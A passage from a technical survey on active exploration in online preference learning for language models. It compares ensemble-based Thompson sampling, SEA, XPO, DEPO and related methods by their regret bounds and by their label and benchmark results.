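AERO used less than half as many labels as online DPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA. Its score was clearly higher than SEA's only for Qwen. For the smaller Llama model, the difference was well within the standard error of about 0.5, and each method was run only once on the 8-billion-parameter model. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the final 8B models had similar style-adjusted scores, with AERO at 17.2, online DPO at 17.7 and the untrained model at 17.0.

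Comparing AERO with online DPO is a weak test of the routing, because online DPO samples two responses to each prompt while AERO chooses among 20. Singhal and colleagues therefore ran a control that sent the same average share of prompts to the rater but picked them at random, with everything else unchanged. Over three runs on Llama-3.2-1B, AERO had a higher average win rate against the starting model at every label count the two had in common. So it helps to send the rater the prompts on which the heads disagree. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO, but it tested a different selection rule.

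The cutoff is less important. Singhal and colleagues also tried replacing Otsu's method with a fixed share, sending the prompts with the highest vote entropy to the rater. Sending 15% of prompts gave a win rate of 66.2% with 10,400 labels, and sending 65% gave 66.8% with 39,800. These are single runs, but they suggest that AERO, which had a win rate of 64% to 65% with about 27,000 labels, still requests far more labels than it needs, and that much of the improvement comes from the ensemble's labels and the larger choice of responses.

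This is a little surprising given how often the ensemble is wrong. In a separate run, Singhal and colleagues had the rater check 6,381 of the ensemble's labels. Only 76.4% matched, even though the heads mostly agreed on these prompts and the ensemble had labeled the pair it was most confident about. The rater was a reward model that always gives the same answer, so rater noise can't explain the mismatches. With human raters, whose answers vary, the ensemble would have worse data to learn from. Singhal and colleagues leave tests with human raters, and on a live service that learns from its own users, to future work.

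AERO needed fewer labels than online DPO but more computing time. Over the three runs on Llama-3.2-1B, AERO used about 160 GPU-hours and 82,000 labels, while online DPO used 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 labels. Each extra GPU-hour saved about 1,200 labels. If people had supplied those 1,200 labels, at the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assume, they would have needed 100 hours.

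## Thompson sampling of response pairs with reward ensembles

In Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, the learner draws one reward function at random from its current beliefs and chooses the response with the highest reward under that function. The probability that it chooses a response therefore equals the probability it assigns to that response being the best. Thompson sampling doesn't use confidence intervals, whereas rules that eliminate responses depend heavily on how wide the learner makes them.

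Suppose a learner in an ordinary bandit has tried one option ten times with eight successes and another twice with one success. If it started with a uniform prior on each success rate, its posterior is now Beta(9,3) for the first option and Beta(2,2) for the second. The learner draws a rate from each posterior and picks the option with the higher draw, so it picks the second option 18% of the time. If that option keeps failing, its posterior narrows around a low rate and the learner picks it less often.

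### Two draws for a duel

A learner that has found the best option can compare it with itself and add no regret. But a learner could also get stuck comparing a poor option with itself, because the result carries no information that would change its beliefs. The D-TS algorithm in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) avoids this by making two separate sets of draws.

D-TS counts the wins for each pair of options, which gives a Beta distribution for the chance that one beats the other. It draws a value from each pair's distribution and picks the option that beats the most others in that draw. To choose the opponent, it makes fresh draws for the chance that each rival beats this option and takes the highest. The option's chance against itself is set at exactly 50%, so it faces itself only when no rival's draw exceeds 50%.

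Wu and Liu also use confidence bounds to remove unlikely winners. In their example, option 1 beats every other option 50.1% of the time, while option 2 loses narrowly to option 1 but always beats the rest. When D-TS samples preference probabilities, option 2 usually beats more options than option 1 does, so without the bounds D-TS could keep choosing it for a long time. The Bradley-Terry model rules out such preferences, since two options that nearly tie must beat any third option about equally often. A learner that samples whole reward functions therefore doesn't need the bounds.

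With $K$ options, the regret of D-TS is at most of order $K^2 \log T$, or $K \log T + K^2 \log\log T$ if one option beats all the others. Neither bound applies to language models, because D-TS needs win counts for a fixed list of options. In a contextual problem, the options change from round to round, as Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) point out in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*. A language model writes new responses to each prompt, so their win counts are all zero.

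### The version for language models

Dwaracherla and colleagues replace the win counts with a reward ensemble, which can score responses that nobody has compared. For each prompt, their algorithm does the following:

1. The language model writes $N$ responses.
2. The learner draws one member of the ensemble at random.
3. It takes the response that this member scores highest.
4. It draws a member again and takes that member's favorite, and repeats this until the favorite differs from the response it already has.
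5. If $K$ draws in a row give the same response, it picks the other response uniformly at random from the candidates.

Under the uncertain beliefs given earlier for the four responses, A has a 63.6% chance of being best, B 35.2%, D 1.2% and C almost none. If the learner could draw from these beliefs exactly, it would choose the pairs with these probabilities:

| Pair | Chance of selection | Average-reward regret |
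|---|---|---|
| (A,B) | 96% | 0.1 |
| (A,D) | 3% | 1.1 |
| (B,D) | 1% | 1.2 |
| Any pair with C | almost 0 | 1.0 to 2.1 |

The expected regret is 0.14 per comparison. Infomax would compare C and D, for a regret of 2.1, and a random pair has an average regret of 1.1. Double Thompson sampling almost always compares A and B, the most useful pair for finding the best response, but it can still select D.

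If the learner allowed repeats, 53% of its duels would pit a response against itself and waste the label. Requiring two different responses avoids this waste but increases regret once the learner is certain. When every member of the ensemble favors A, step 5 pairs A with a random choice from B, C and D. The average regret is then 0.73 per comparison, five times as high as when the learner was still unsure. Cumulative regret therefore keeps growing in proportion to the number of comparisons, so a live service would have to stop requesting them once the learner is certain.

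The method also handles near-copies poorly, because step 4 accepts any response that differs from the one already chosen, even if only by a comma. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that D-TS tends to explore every potential winner. If a language model writes ten versions of the same excellent answer, Thompson sampling may likewise waste many comparisons deciding between them.

### Building beliefs from heads on a frozen model

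Sampling from the exact posterior over reward functions is impractical for a large neural network. As a general substitute, *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose output depends on both its input and a randomly drawn value $z$, called the epistemic index. If the output changes with $z$, more data could change the prediction. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) explains that an ensemble is one such network, where $z$ is the number of a member chosen uniformly at random.

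Dwaracherla and colleagues build their ensemble on Gemini Nano, a small Google language model whose weights they leave unchanged. Its last layer represents a prompt and response together as a list of numbers. Ten small networks, called heads, each convert this list into a reward. Each head has two hidden layers of 128 units. Gemini Nano processes each response only once, so ten heads take little more compute than one.

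The heads start with different random weights. In outline, head $k$ trains by minimizing

$$\lambda\,\|\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k\| \;-\; \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\theta_k$ are its weights, $\tilde\theta_k$ are its random starting weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull toward them. The sum is the usual reward model loss. Ordinary regularization pulls weights toward zero, which would make the heads similar even for kinds of responses on which there are no data. Here, each head keeps its own random opinion until comparisons overrule it, so the heads continue to disagree where data are scarce.

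This method gets the pattern of uncertainty roughly right but can make the heads overconfident. In a simpler case, raters give numerical scores with a noise of 1, rewards are linear, the penalty is squared, and the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1. After four labels on a feature, the correct uncertainty about its weight is $1/\sqrt{5} = 0.45$, but the heads' weights have a spread of only $1/5 = 0.20$. After 100 labels, the correct uncertainty is 0.10 and the spread is 0.01. The heads converge too soon because they all fit the same labels, including the noise. A common remedy is to train each head on its own random resampling of the data. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach in an earlier proposal for Thompson sampling with an ensemble, limited to a deliberately simple artificial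 problem.

A small ensemble also can't represent small probabilities. If ten heads were independent draws from the beliefs about A, B, C and D, there would be an 89% chance that none ranked D first. In that case, the learner could choose D only through the random fallback. Still, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the performance of double Thompson sampling leveled off at around ten heads.

To reduce computation, Osband and colleagues propose the epinet, a small network that takes the large model's internal features and a random vector $z$ and adds its output to the large model's prediction. On the image recognition benchmark ImageNet, an epinet represented uncertainty better than an ensemble of 100 full networks, while using less computation than two of them.

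### Testing whether the disagreement means anything

Heads can disagree for reasons other than missing data, so the ensemble needs a test. The usual loss is not enough because it scores one prediction at a time. In the earlier examples, raters split evenly over two boat names, and they prefer one of two tax explanations 95% of the time, although the learner doesn't know which. A point estimate, meaning a single reward model without uncertainty, might give each response in both pairs a 50% chance of being preferred. For the tax explanations, an ensemble might have half its heads at 95% and half at 5%, which also averages 50%.

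Joint predictive loss scores the probability that a model gives to several labels together. A model that gives 50% every time treats ten labels on the tax explanations as ten coin tosses. The ensemble predicts that nearly all ten will favor the same explanation, which is what happens. The expected losses, with lower being better, are:

| Labels to predict | Point estimate | Heads split between 95% and 5% |
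|---|---|---|
| One label on either pair | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ten labels on the tax explanations | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Ten labels on the boat names | 6.9 | 12.1 |

The joint loss therefore rewards disagreement that more data would settle and penalizes disagreement over comparisons that are truly 50/50. Osband and colleagues prove that a small joint loss guarantees choices close to the best possible, while a model with a small loss on single predictions can still lead to choices no better than random guessing.

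In practice, the test has to choose which queries to predict together. Randomly chosen queries usually have little to do with each other, so knowing one answer barely helps with the next. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) show this in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*. In logistic regression with five or more features, even 10,000 random inputs were too few to produce a factor-of-two gap between an ideal predictor and one that always gives 50%. Repeating a single query is also a weak test, because a model that expects the same answer to every query could pass. They propose dyadic sampling, which picks two queries at random and then draws, say, ten labels from those two. They acknowledge that a model can do well on this test and badly on larger sets of queries.

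Dwaracherla and colleagues applied the dyadic test after training on 40,000 comparisons. The ensemble and a point estimate had similar losses on single predictions, but the ensemble's joint loss was much lower. This is encouraging because the ensemble's heads share one pretrained model, and Gleave and Irving suspected that such sharing made their own ensemble's disagreement uninformative. But the test covers preferences in general, so it provides little evidence about whether the heads disagree where they should among the few best responses.

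### The Gemini Nano experiment

Dwaracherla and colleagues then measured how many comparisons different selection rules need. At each step, the learner received 32 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset of requests for help, and Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each. For each prompt, the learner picked two responses and received a preference between the two. It then updated its reward model using the latest 3,200 comparisons.

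The answers came from a feedback simulator, a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human choices. It matched about 75% of held-out human choices. The simulator drew each answer at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its answers were substantially noisy, as real raters' answers are. When shown the same pair twice, it chose the same response only 62% of the time on average, which corresponds to a 75:25 split between the two responses.

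The team never updated the language model. To test a reward model, they had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and picked the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. The score was the simulator's average probability of preferring these responses to ordinary Gemini Nano responses. This best-of-100 procedure replaces training the policy, which avoids the instability of reinforcement learning.

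The experiment compared passive sampling with three active rules. Boltzmann exploration uses a point estimate of the reward and selects each response with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls the randomness. Infomax and double Thompson sampling use the ten heads. Double Thompson sampling redraws up to 30 times before falling back to a random choice.

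Averaged over five runs, double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the win rate that passive sampling reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept choosing comparisons whose information did not help find good responses. This fits the four-response example, in which infomax compares C and D. When the learner has almost no data, nearly any information helps, but the difference between two bad responses matters less once it has found some good ones.

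Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules that don't use uncertainty estimates. It worked best at low temperatures, where it mostly compares the two responses with the highest estimated rewards. In the four-response example, it would pick A and B, as double Thompson sampling nearly always does. The two rules differ when a response has a slightly lower estimated reward but high uncertainty. If D's estimate were 0.5 instead of −1.2, with the same standard deviation of 1.0, D would have about a 27% chance of being best. Thompson sampling would then test D often, while Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature would keep comparing A and B.

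Dwaracherla and colleagues trace one such case, in which the simulator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. At some points the ensemble's average prediction favored the wrong response, but its uncertainty range still included the right one, and the average eventually favored the right one too. The Boltzmann learner ended up favoring the wrong response. The case illustrates the mechanism, but a single prompt can't show how common it is.

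The tenfold saving depends on where one measures it on the learning curves. All the curves level off, and when the passive curve is nearly flat, a small difference in win rate corresponds to thousands of comparisons. The flattening is also a reason to doubt Dwaracherla and colleagues' suggestion that the saving could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions. They attribute the flattening to the reward model's limited capacity. Wider heads didn't help the point estimate much, so the frozen features may be the limit. They leave training the underlying language model for later work.

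### SEA

Liu and colleagues keep the reward ensemble but also train the policy as comparisons arrive. For each prompt, the current policy generates 20 responses. Their method, SEA, draws one of the ensemble's 20 reward heads and picks the response that head scores highest as the first of the pair. How SEA picks the second depends on who reads the pair.

For live users, SEA draws further heads until one ranks a different response highest, as in double Thompson sampling. For paid annotators, it picks the response whose probability of beating the first response varies most across the heads. The annotation rule reflects a known weakness of Thompson sampling when only the final policy matters. A learner that assigns 95% probability to one response being best keeps choosing it and learns slowly about the alternatives.

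In the four-response example with exact beliefs, the annotation rule pairs A with B 64% of the time, B with D 35%, and D with C 1%. Its expected regret is 0.51 per comparison, compared with 0.14 under the rule for live users. Comparing B with D is useful even though A is the most likely winner, because the answer improves the estimate of B, which could be the best.

After each batch, SEA updates the heads and the policy. Once it has collected 1,000 samples, only about 70% of the policy's training labels come from the rater, and the rest come from randomly drawn heads. The heads' labels train the policy to write responses that individual heads score highly, which gives Thompson sampling better candidates. The heads train only on the rater's labels.

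Liu and colleagues tested the annotation version on summaries of Reddit posts, with a budget of 50,000 comparisons and three runs per setting. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. The baselines were offline training, online training with passive sampling, and two active methods based on DPO, called APL and XPO. APL uses the policy's implicit rewards to select pairs, and XPO adds a loss term that encourages optimism.

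SEA did better than offline and passive online training at all three model sizes, whether it used DPO or either of two other losses. With DPO, it needed between a half and a fifth as many comparisons as passive online training. APL helped a lot at 1 billion parameters but hardly at all at 6.9 billion. XPO gave a small gain for the smallest model and none for the larger ones. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the rater, all the curves became noisier and XPO overtook passive sampling, but SEA remained the best.

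These savings are smaller than the tenfold figure for Gemini Nano, but the baseline is also stronger, because its policy improves during training. Liu and colleagues tested how much policy training matters with a 1-billion-parameter model. A version of SEA that left the policy fixed and only learned rewards, as Dwaracherla and colleagues did, stopped improving once the ensemble had converged. Choosing the best of a fixed model's responses can't produce a response the model would never write. When the policy was also trained, active selection improved on passive sampling, and adding labels from the ensemble's heads improved the result further. Part of SEA's saving therefore comes from these machine labels rather than from better selection of response pairs.

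An experiment with the same model compared three selection rules. Double Thompson sampling, the rule for live users, gave the best responses during training, and a rule that picked the pair with the most uncertain reward difference gave the worst. But the final policy improved fastest under the annotation rule, then the pure uncertainty rule, then double Thompson sampling. In the Gemini Nano experiment, double Thompson sampling had produced better final responses than infomax. One likely reason for the difference is that SEA trains the policy directly on the compared pairs, and two responses of similar quality give DPO a weaker training signal.

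### What the theory covers

Li and colleagues prove a regret bound for a form of Thompson sampling with linear rewards. Their algorithm, FGTS.CDB, draws two weight vectors independently and shows the best response under each. It allows the two responses to be the same. The beliefs behind the draws include an extra term, called feel-good exploration. For the draw that chooses $y_t$, the probability of a weight vector $\theta$ is proportional to its prior probability times

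$$\exp\Big(\sum_{s<t} \Big[\eta \log \sigma\big(\theta \cdot z_s^{\text{win}}\big) + \mu \max_{y}\; \theta \cdot \big(\phi(x_s,y) - \phi(x_s,y_s')\big)\Big]\Big).$$

Here $z_s^{\text{win}}$ is the winner's features minus the loser's in round $s$, so the first term measures how well $\theta$ explains the choices. The second term favors weights under which the best available response would have beaten $y_s'$ by a wide margin. The other draw uses $y_s$ in place of $y_s'$.

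The extra term makes the learner more optimistic. It comes from *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which shows that ordinary Thompson sampling does not always try optimistic models often enough. With this term, the expected average-reward regret is at most of order $d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms. This rate matches the lower bound for an unlimited set of responses. The constant is about $10e^B$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward magnitude. With rewards between −5 and 5 and $d = 10$ features, for the first 9 million rounds the bound is higher than the largest possible regret, even without its logarithmic terms.

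In simulations, the algorithm did much better than this. Over 2,500 rounds with 32 responses and up to 15 features, it had lower regret than Maximum-Informative-Pair and other confidence-bound methods. It also performed well with $\mu = 0$, which removes the feel-good term and leaves ordinary Thompson sampling. Li and colleagues did not prove a theorem for that version, but the result suggests that practical algorithms lose little by omitting the term.

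The theorem also requires exact draws from the beliefs about the weights. Li and colleagues approximate these with Langevin sampling, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to fit all past comparisons and adds random noise at each step. This is feasible for 15 weights but takes a lot of computation for a reward model with millions. An ensemble avoids that computation by reusing a few trained heads, but their spread may not match the correct uncertainty.

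One corollary gives regret of order $\sqrt{dT \log N}$ when there are only $N$ possible weight vectors and one of them is exactly right. This bound would be small for an ensemble of ten or twenty heads, but no trained head will be exactly right. If no head ranks the best response first, the learner may keep failing to choose it.

The theorem would not cover the practical algorithm even if the ensemble were perfect. The proof relies on the two responses being independent given the earlier data, but the algorithm redraws the second response until it differs from the first. Redrawing also forces the learner to show a response other than the one it rates highest in every round, so its regret can't stay within a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ when the best response is clearly better than the rest.

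## Pairing a best-guess response with an exploring one

Double Thompson sampling chooses both responses in a comparison the same way, by drawing a random reward function for each and taking the response that scores highest under it. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a different policy for each response. One comes from a main agent, which answers as well as the data allow. The other comes from an enhancer, a policy chosen to make the comparison informative. The paper's theorems count only the main agent's regret, so the enhancer can try responses that may be worse.

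### The main agent and the enhancer

The algorithm collects comparisons in batches. For each batch, the learner does the following:

1. It fits a reward estimate $\hat r$ to all the comparisons so far.
2. It takes as main agent $\pi_1$ the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective under $\hat r$.
3. It takes as enhancer the policy whose advantage over $\pi_1$ is most uncertain, among the policies that could still be the best.
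4. For each prompt in the batch, a rater compares one response from each policy.

Rewards are linear in known features, so a policy's expected reward depends only on its average features $\phi(x,\pi)$. In this section $\beta$ is the price of the KL penalty, and $c$ is the multiplier in the confidence bound. A policy $\pi$ could still be the best if, averaged over prompts,

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1) \;\le\; c\,\|\phi(x,\pi)-\phi(x,\pi_1)\|_{V^{-1}} .$$

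The left side is how much switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi$ would lose if $\hat r$ were exactly right. The right side is the uncertainty about the difference between their rewards. This is the same test used for surviving responses, applied to whole policies.

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ always passes. Write $J$ for the true regularized objective and $\hat J$ for the same objective under $\hat r$. Since $J(\pi^*) \ge J(\pi_1)$,

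$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_1) = \hat J(\pi_1)-\hat J(\pi^*) \le \big[\hat J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_1)\big]-\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*)\big].$$

The KL penalties cancel inside each bracket, leaving the error in the estimated reward difference between the two policies. By the confidence bound, this error is at most the right side of the test.

The test is fairly loose. The four responses and uncertainties from the earlier example illustrate this, with $\beta = 0.5$, a reference policy that gives each response 25%, and a confidence width of two standard deviations. The main agent gives A 59% and B 39%. A policy that always answers D fails the test because its estimated loss of 2.47 exceeds its uncertainty of 2.04. But a policy that answers D 70% of the time and otherwise copies the main agent has an estimated loss and an uncertainty of about 1.43 each, so it is at the limit. An enhancer that maximizes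 uncertainty would choose a policy close to this one. The average-reward regret would then be about 0.85 per comparison, six times that of double Thompson sampling. This design therefore suits paid annotators better than live users.

To bring the main agent within $\epsilon$ of the optimal regularized objective, the theorem requires a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

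which is also what one gets by converting a cumulative regret bound of $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$. The comparisons come in a small number of large batches. With 10 features, $\kappa = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, there are about 36 batches of 25,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. That fits the way companies work, as they tend to retrain on new labels every week or so. The theorem guarantees only that the main agent is good after at least one of the batches, so the team has to find that version with a validation set.

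Xiong and colleagues also analyze a simpler option in which the reference policy always supplies the second response. This option requires no uncertainty estimate, but the existing data must cover the features that separate the optimal policy from the reference policy.

### What the practical substitutes leave out

A large neural network has no simple formula for its uncertainty, and nobody can search over all language models for the most uncertain one. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest substitutes for the enhancer, some of which Anthropic and Meta had already used. The last row of the table shows a related method from later work.

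| Source of the responses | What it keeps from the theory | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints from one training run | Two policies that differ moderately | Any use of uncertainty |
| The same model at another temperature | A main agent and a more varied copy | Any use of uncertainty or reward |
| One sample against the best of $n$ | A limit on the distance between the policies | Uncertainty, replaced by a high reward score |
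| The best of $n$ against the worst of $n$ | Two responses that differ | The main agent, and the test for policies that could be best |

Best-of-$n$ sampling comes closest to the theory. Its KL divergence from the main agent is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 for eight samples. But this limit doesn't depend on the amount of data, whereas the limit in the theory tightens as the learner becomes more certain.

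Comparing the best sample with the worst is almost the opposite of the approach the theory supports. If rewards across samples are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best and worst of eight differ by about 2.8 on average. Under the reward model, the better one then has about a 94% chance of winning, so the rater's answer usually adds little information. Such a pair may still be useful for DPO training because it provides a strong contrast.

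The experiments don't test the enhancer. In the main experiment, Xiong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 77,000 comparisons, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. Offline DPO reached an average reward of 2.15. A version that collected 52,000 of the comparisons during training reached 2.67, but its second responses came from the starting model, which is the option without exploration. An offline method that trained on labels from its own learned reward model reached 2.59 without new labels from the rater.

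Best-of-8 sampling with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model beat offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds. The experiment had no online baseline that compared two ordinary samples, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the choice of pairs.

### Exploration inside the training loss

A different approach changes how the language model trains, so that it writes more exploratory responses in the first place. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, do this with one extra term in the DPO loss. In each round of their method, XPO, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other, $y_s'$. The next policy minimizes

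$$\alpha\sum_{s}\log\pi(y_s'\mid x_s)\;-\;\sum_s\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_s^w\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s^w\mid x_s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_s^l\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s^l\mid x_s)}\right),$$

where $y_s^w$ won the comparison and $y_s^l$ lost it. The term with $\alpha$ lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, whether they won or lost. This leaves more probability for responses that the reference policy seldom gives.

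It is not obvious that this amounts to optimism about rewards. Recall that a policy's implicit reward satisfies $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = r - \beta\log Z(x)$. Averaging over responses from the reference policy gives

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta\log Z(x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)].$$

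The quantity $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest regularized objective that any policy could reach if $r$ were the true reward. The extra term therefore favors reward functions under which the best policy would beat the reference policy by a wide margin, while the DPO loss favors those that explain the raters' choices.

The left side also equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, so the term rewards distance from the reference policy and doesn't measure uncertainty. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses probabilities of 90% and 10%, there are no comparisons yet, and $\beta = 0.5$. Estimating the rare response's reward as 1 higher than the other's gives a bonus of 0.15, while estimating it as 1 lower gives 0.05. The policy therefore shifts toward the rare response. Once raters have repeatedly rejected that response, the DPO loss outweighs the bonus.

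### Coverability and the XPO theorem

How much exploration a problem requires depends on how different the candidate policies are. Xie and colleagues measure this by coverability,

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)=\min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{x,y}\;\frac{d^{\pi}(x,y)}{\mu(x,y)},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration, and $d^\pi(x,y)$ is the probability that prompt $x$ arrives and $\pi$ answers $y$. One looks for a single distribution $\mu$ that gives every response nearly as much probability as any policy in the set would.

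With one prompt and two possible responses, coverability is at most 2, because no policy can give either response more than twice the probability that a 50/50 distribution does. The reference policy may still have very poor coverage. If it gives the better response a probability of 0.01%, a policy that always gives that response is 10,000 times as likely to produce it.

The theorem assumes that $\Pi$ contains the optimal regularized policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the best policy from $T$ rounds then has a shortfall in the regularized objective of at most order

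$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the range of rewards, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest implicit reward in the set. The number of comparisons needed to reach a shortfall of $\epsilon$ therefore grows in proportion to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The bound doesn't get exponentially worse as $\beta$ shrinks, which is the main advance over passive sampling. Xie and colleagues construct a two-response problem where, with constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 short of the optimum for the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. The reference policy almost never gives the better response, so DPO doesn't learn about it. This lasts 134,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$ but only 32 at $\beta = 0.03$, so the result is a concern only when the penalty is very weak.

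XPO's bound also has an exponential factor. The number of comparisons grows as $e^{4R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range. This factor is 55 for a range of 1 and 485 million for a range of 5. Chen and colleagues designed SE-POPO to remove it by raising the quality of the second response in stages. The bound also depends on coverability, which is unknown for real language models and in the worst case is as large as the number of possible responses. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, but the loss isn't convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks.

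Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a preference model as the rater. Compared with iterative DPO on the same amount of data, XPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 27.3% to 29.4% and the Arena-Hard score from 24.9 to 27.2. It also avoided most of DPO's loss on grade-school mathematics problems. But Xie and colleagues warn that results on the two chat benchmarks can vary by three or four points between training runs, which is more than either gain. XPO also gained little in the tests of SEA described earlier.

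### SELM, VPO and COPO

Two other groups proposed similar bonuses at almost the same time, in *Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM, 2024) and *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024). Both methods start from the reward model, which they fit to the choices while also favoring reward functions under which the best policy would do well. VPO can reverse the sign of this bonus for offline data, where it is safer to be pessimistic about responses that nobody has compared.

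Comparisons don't fix the reward's zero point, so a learner could increase these bonuses without exploring, just by adding 100 to every reward. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that a version of this problem occurs under the KL penalty, where a reward model trained with the bonus yields the same policies as one trained without it. The paper adds a correction that depends on the reference policy, and reports better results than passive sampling.

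Their proof covers the bonus in its plain form. Measuring rewards relative to the reference policy's average, as XPO's term does, removes the loophole, so the bonus does change the policy. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes VPO's bonus as coming from a "calibrated policy", so the objection probably doesn't apply to VPO as people run it.

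The guarantees differ more than the methods do. According to Xie and colleagues, SELM was presented without a bound on the number of comparisons, and VPO's bound covers only linear rewards and grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. They add that exploration helped in both methods' experiments. SELM improved Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, with little extra computation.

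*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) introduces COPO, which comes closer to measuring uncertainty. COPO adds a small network that estimates how often the learner has seen similar prompts and responses, and gives a larger bonus to unfamiliar ones. It did better than other leading online methods on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. Novelty is still a rough guide, because a response can be unfamiliar and obviously bad.

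### A bonus computed from past comparisons

Zhang and colleagues bring back the confidence width from linear bandits. Their method, DEPO, represents each response by the average of a frozen language model's internal features, compressed to 512 numbers. It builds the data matrix $V$ from the feature differences $z$ in past comparisons and gives each pair the uncertainty $b = c\,\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$. The policy's training objective then includes a bonus for an optimistic win rate against the sampler, the policy that writes the second response:

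$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+b(x,y,y')\right)\right].$$

Without $b$, this is the win-rate bonus of Chen and colleagues, listed as POPO in the table below. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also adds an explicit confidence bonus to the reward. It covers a wider family of penalties than KL and pairs the current policy with the previous one.

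Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that depends on how varied the collected comparisons are. If every direction in feature space has an average squared variation of at least $\gamma$, the regret from exploration is of order $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$, compared with $d\sqrt{T}$ in general. The new rate can't be better than the general one in order of magnitude, although they present it as an improvement. Feature differences have a length of at most 1, so their average squared variation over all $d$ directions adds up to at most 1, and $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$. The two rates are equal when $\gamma = 1/d$, and the new one is worse when $\gamma$ is smaller.

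The experiments are more favorable. DEPO had the best result on most benchmarks after three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model as the rater. The table also includes a separate LiveCodeBench experiment, in which a 7-billion-parameter coding model learned from which of two programs passed more tests. All figures are percentages.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate on held-out prompts | LiveCodeBench, easy problems |
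|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 57.6 |
| XPO | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 58.4 |
| POPO | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 58.2 |
| DEPO | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 74.1 ± 0.5 | 62.5 |

All three exploration methods beat DPO by more than the stated error on AlpacaEval 2.0, so the evidence for XPO's bonus is stronger than it was in 2024. The differences are small on held-out prompts.

It is less clear that DEPO's advantage comes from its uncertainty estimate. The practical version scales $b$ so that a typical pair gets a value of about 0.02. Adding 0.02 inside the logistic function changes a win probability by at most half a percentage point, so the training objective is almost the same as POPO's. The practical version also computes the bonus only on past comparisons, where $b$ is a fixed number, so the policy can't increase its bonus by moving probability toward uncertain responses, as it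 can in the theory.

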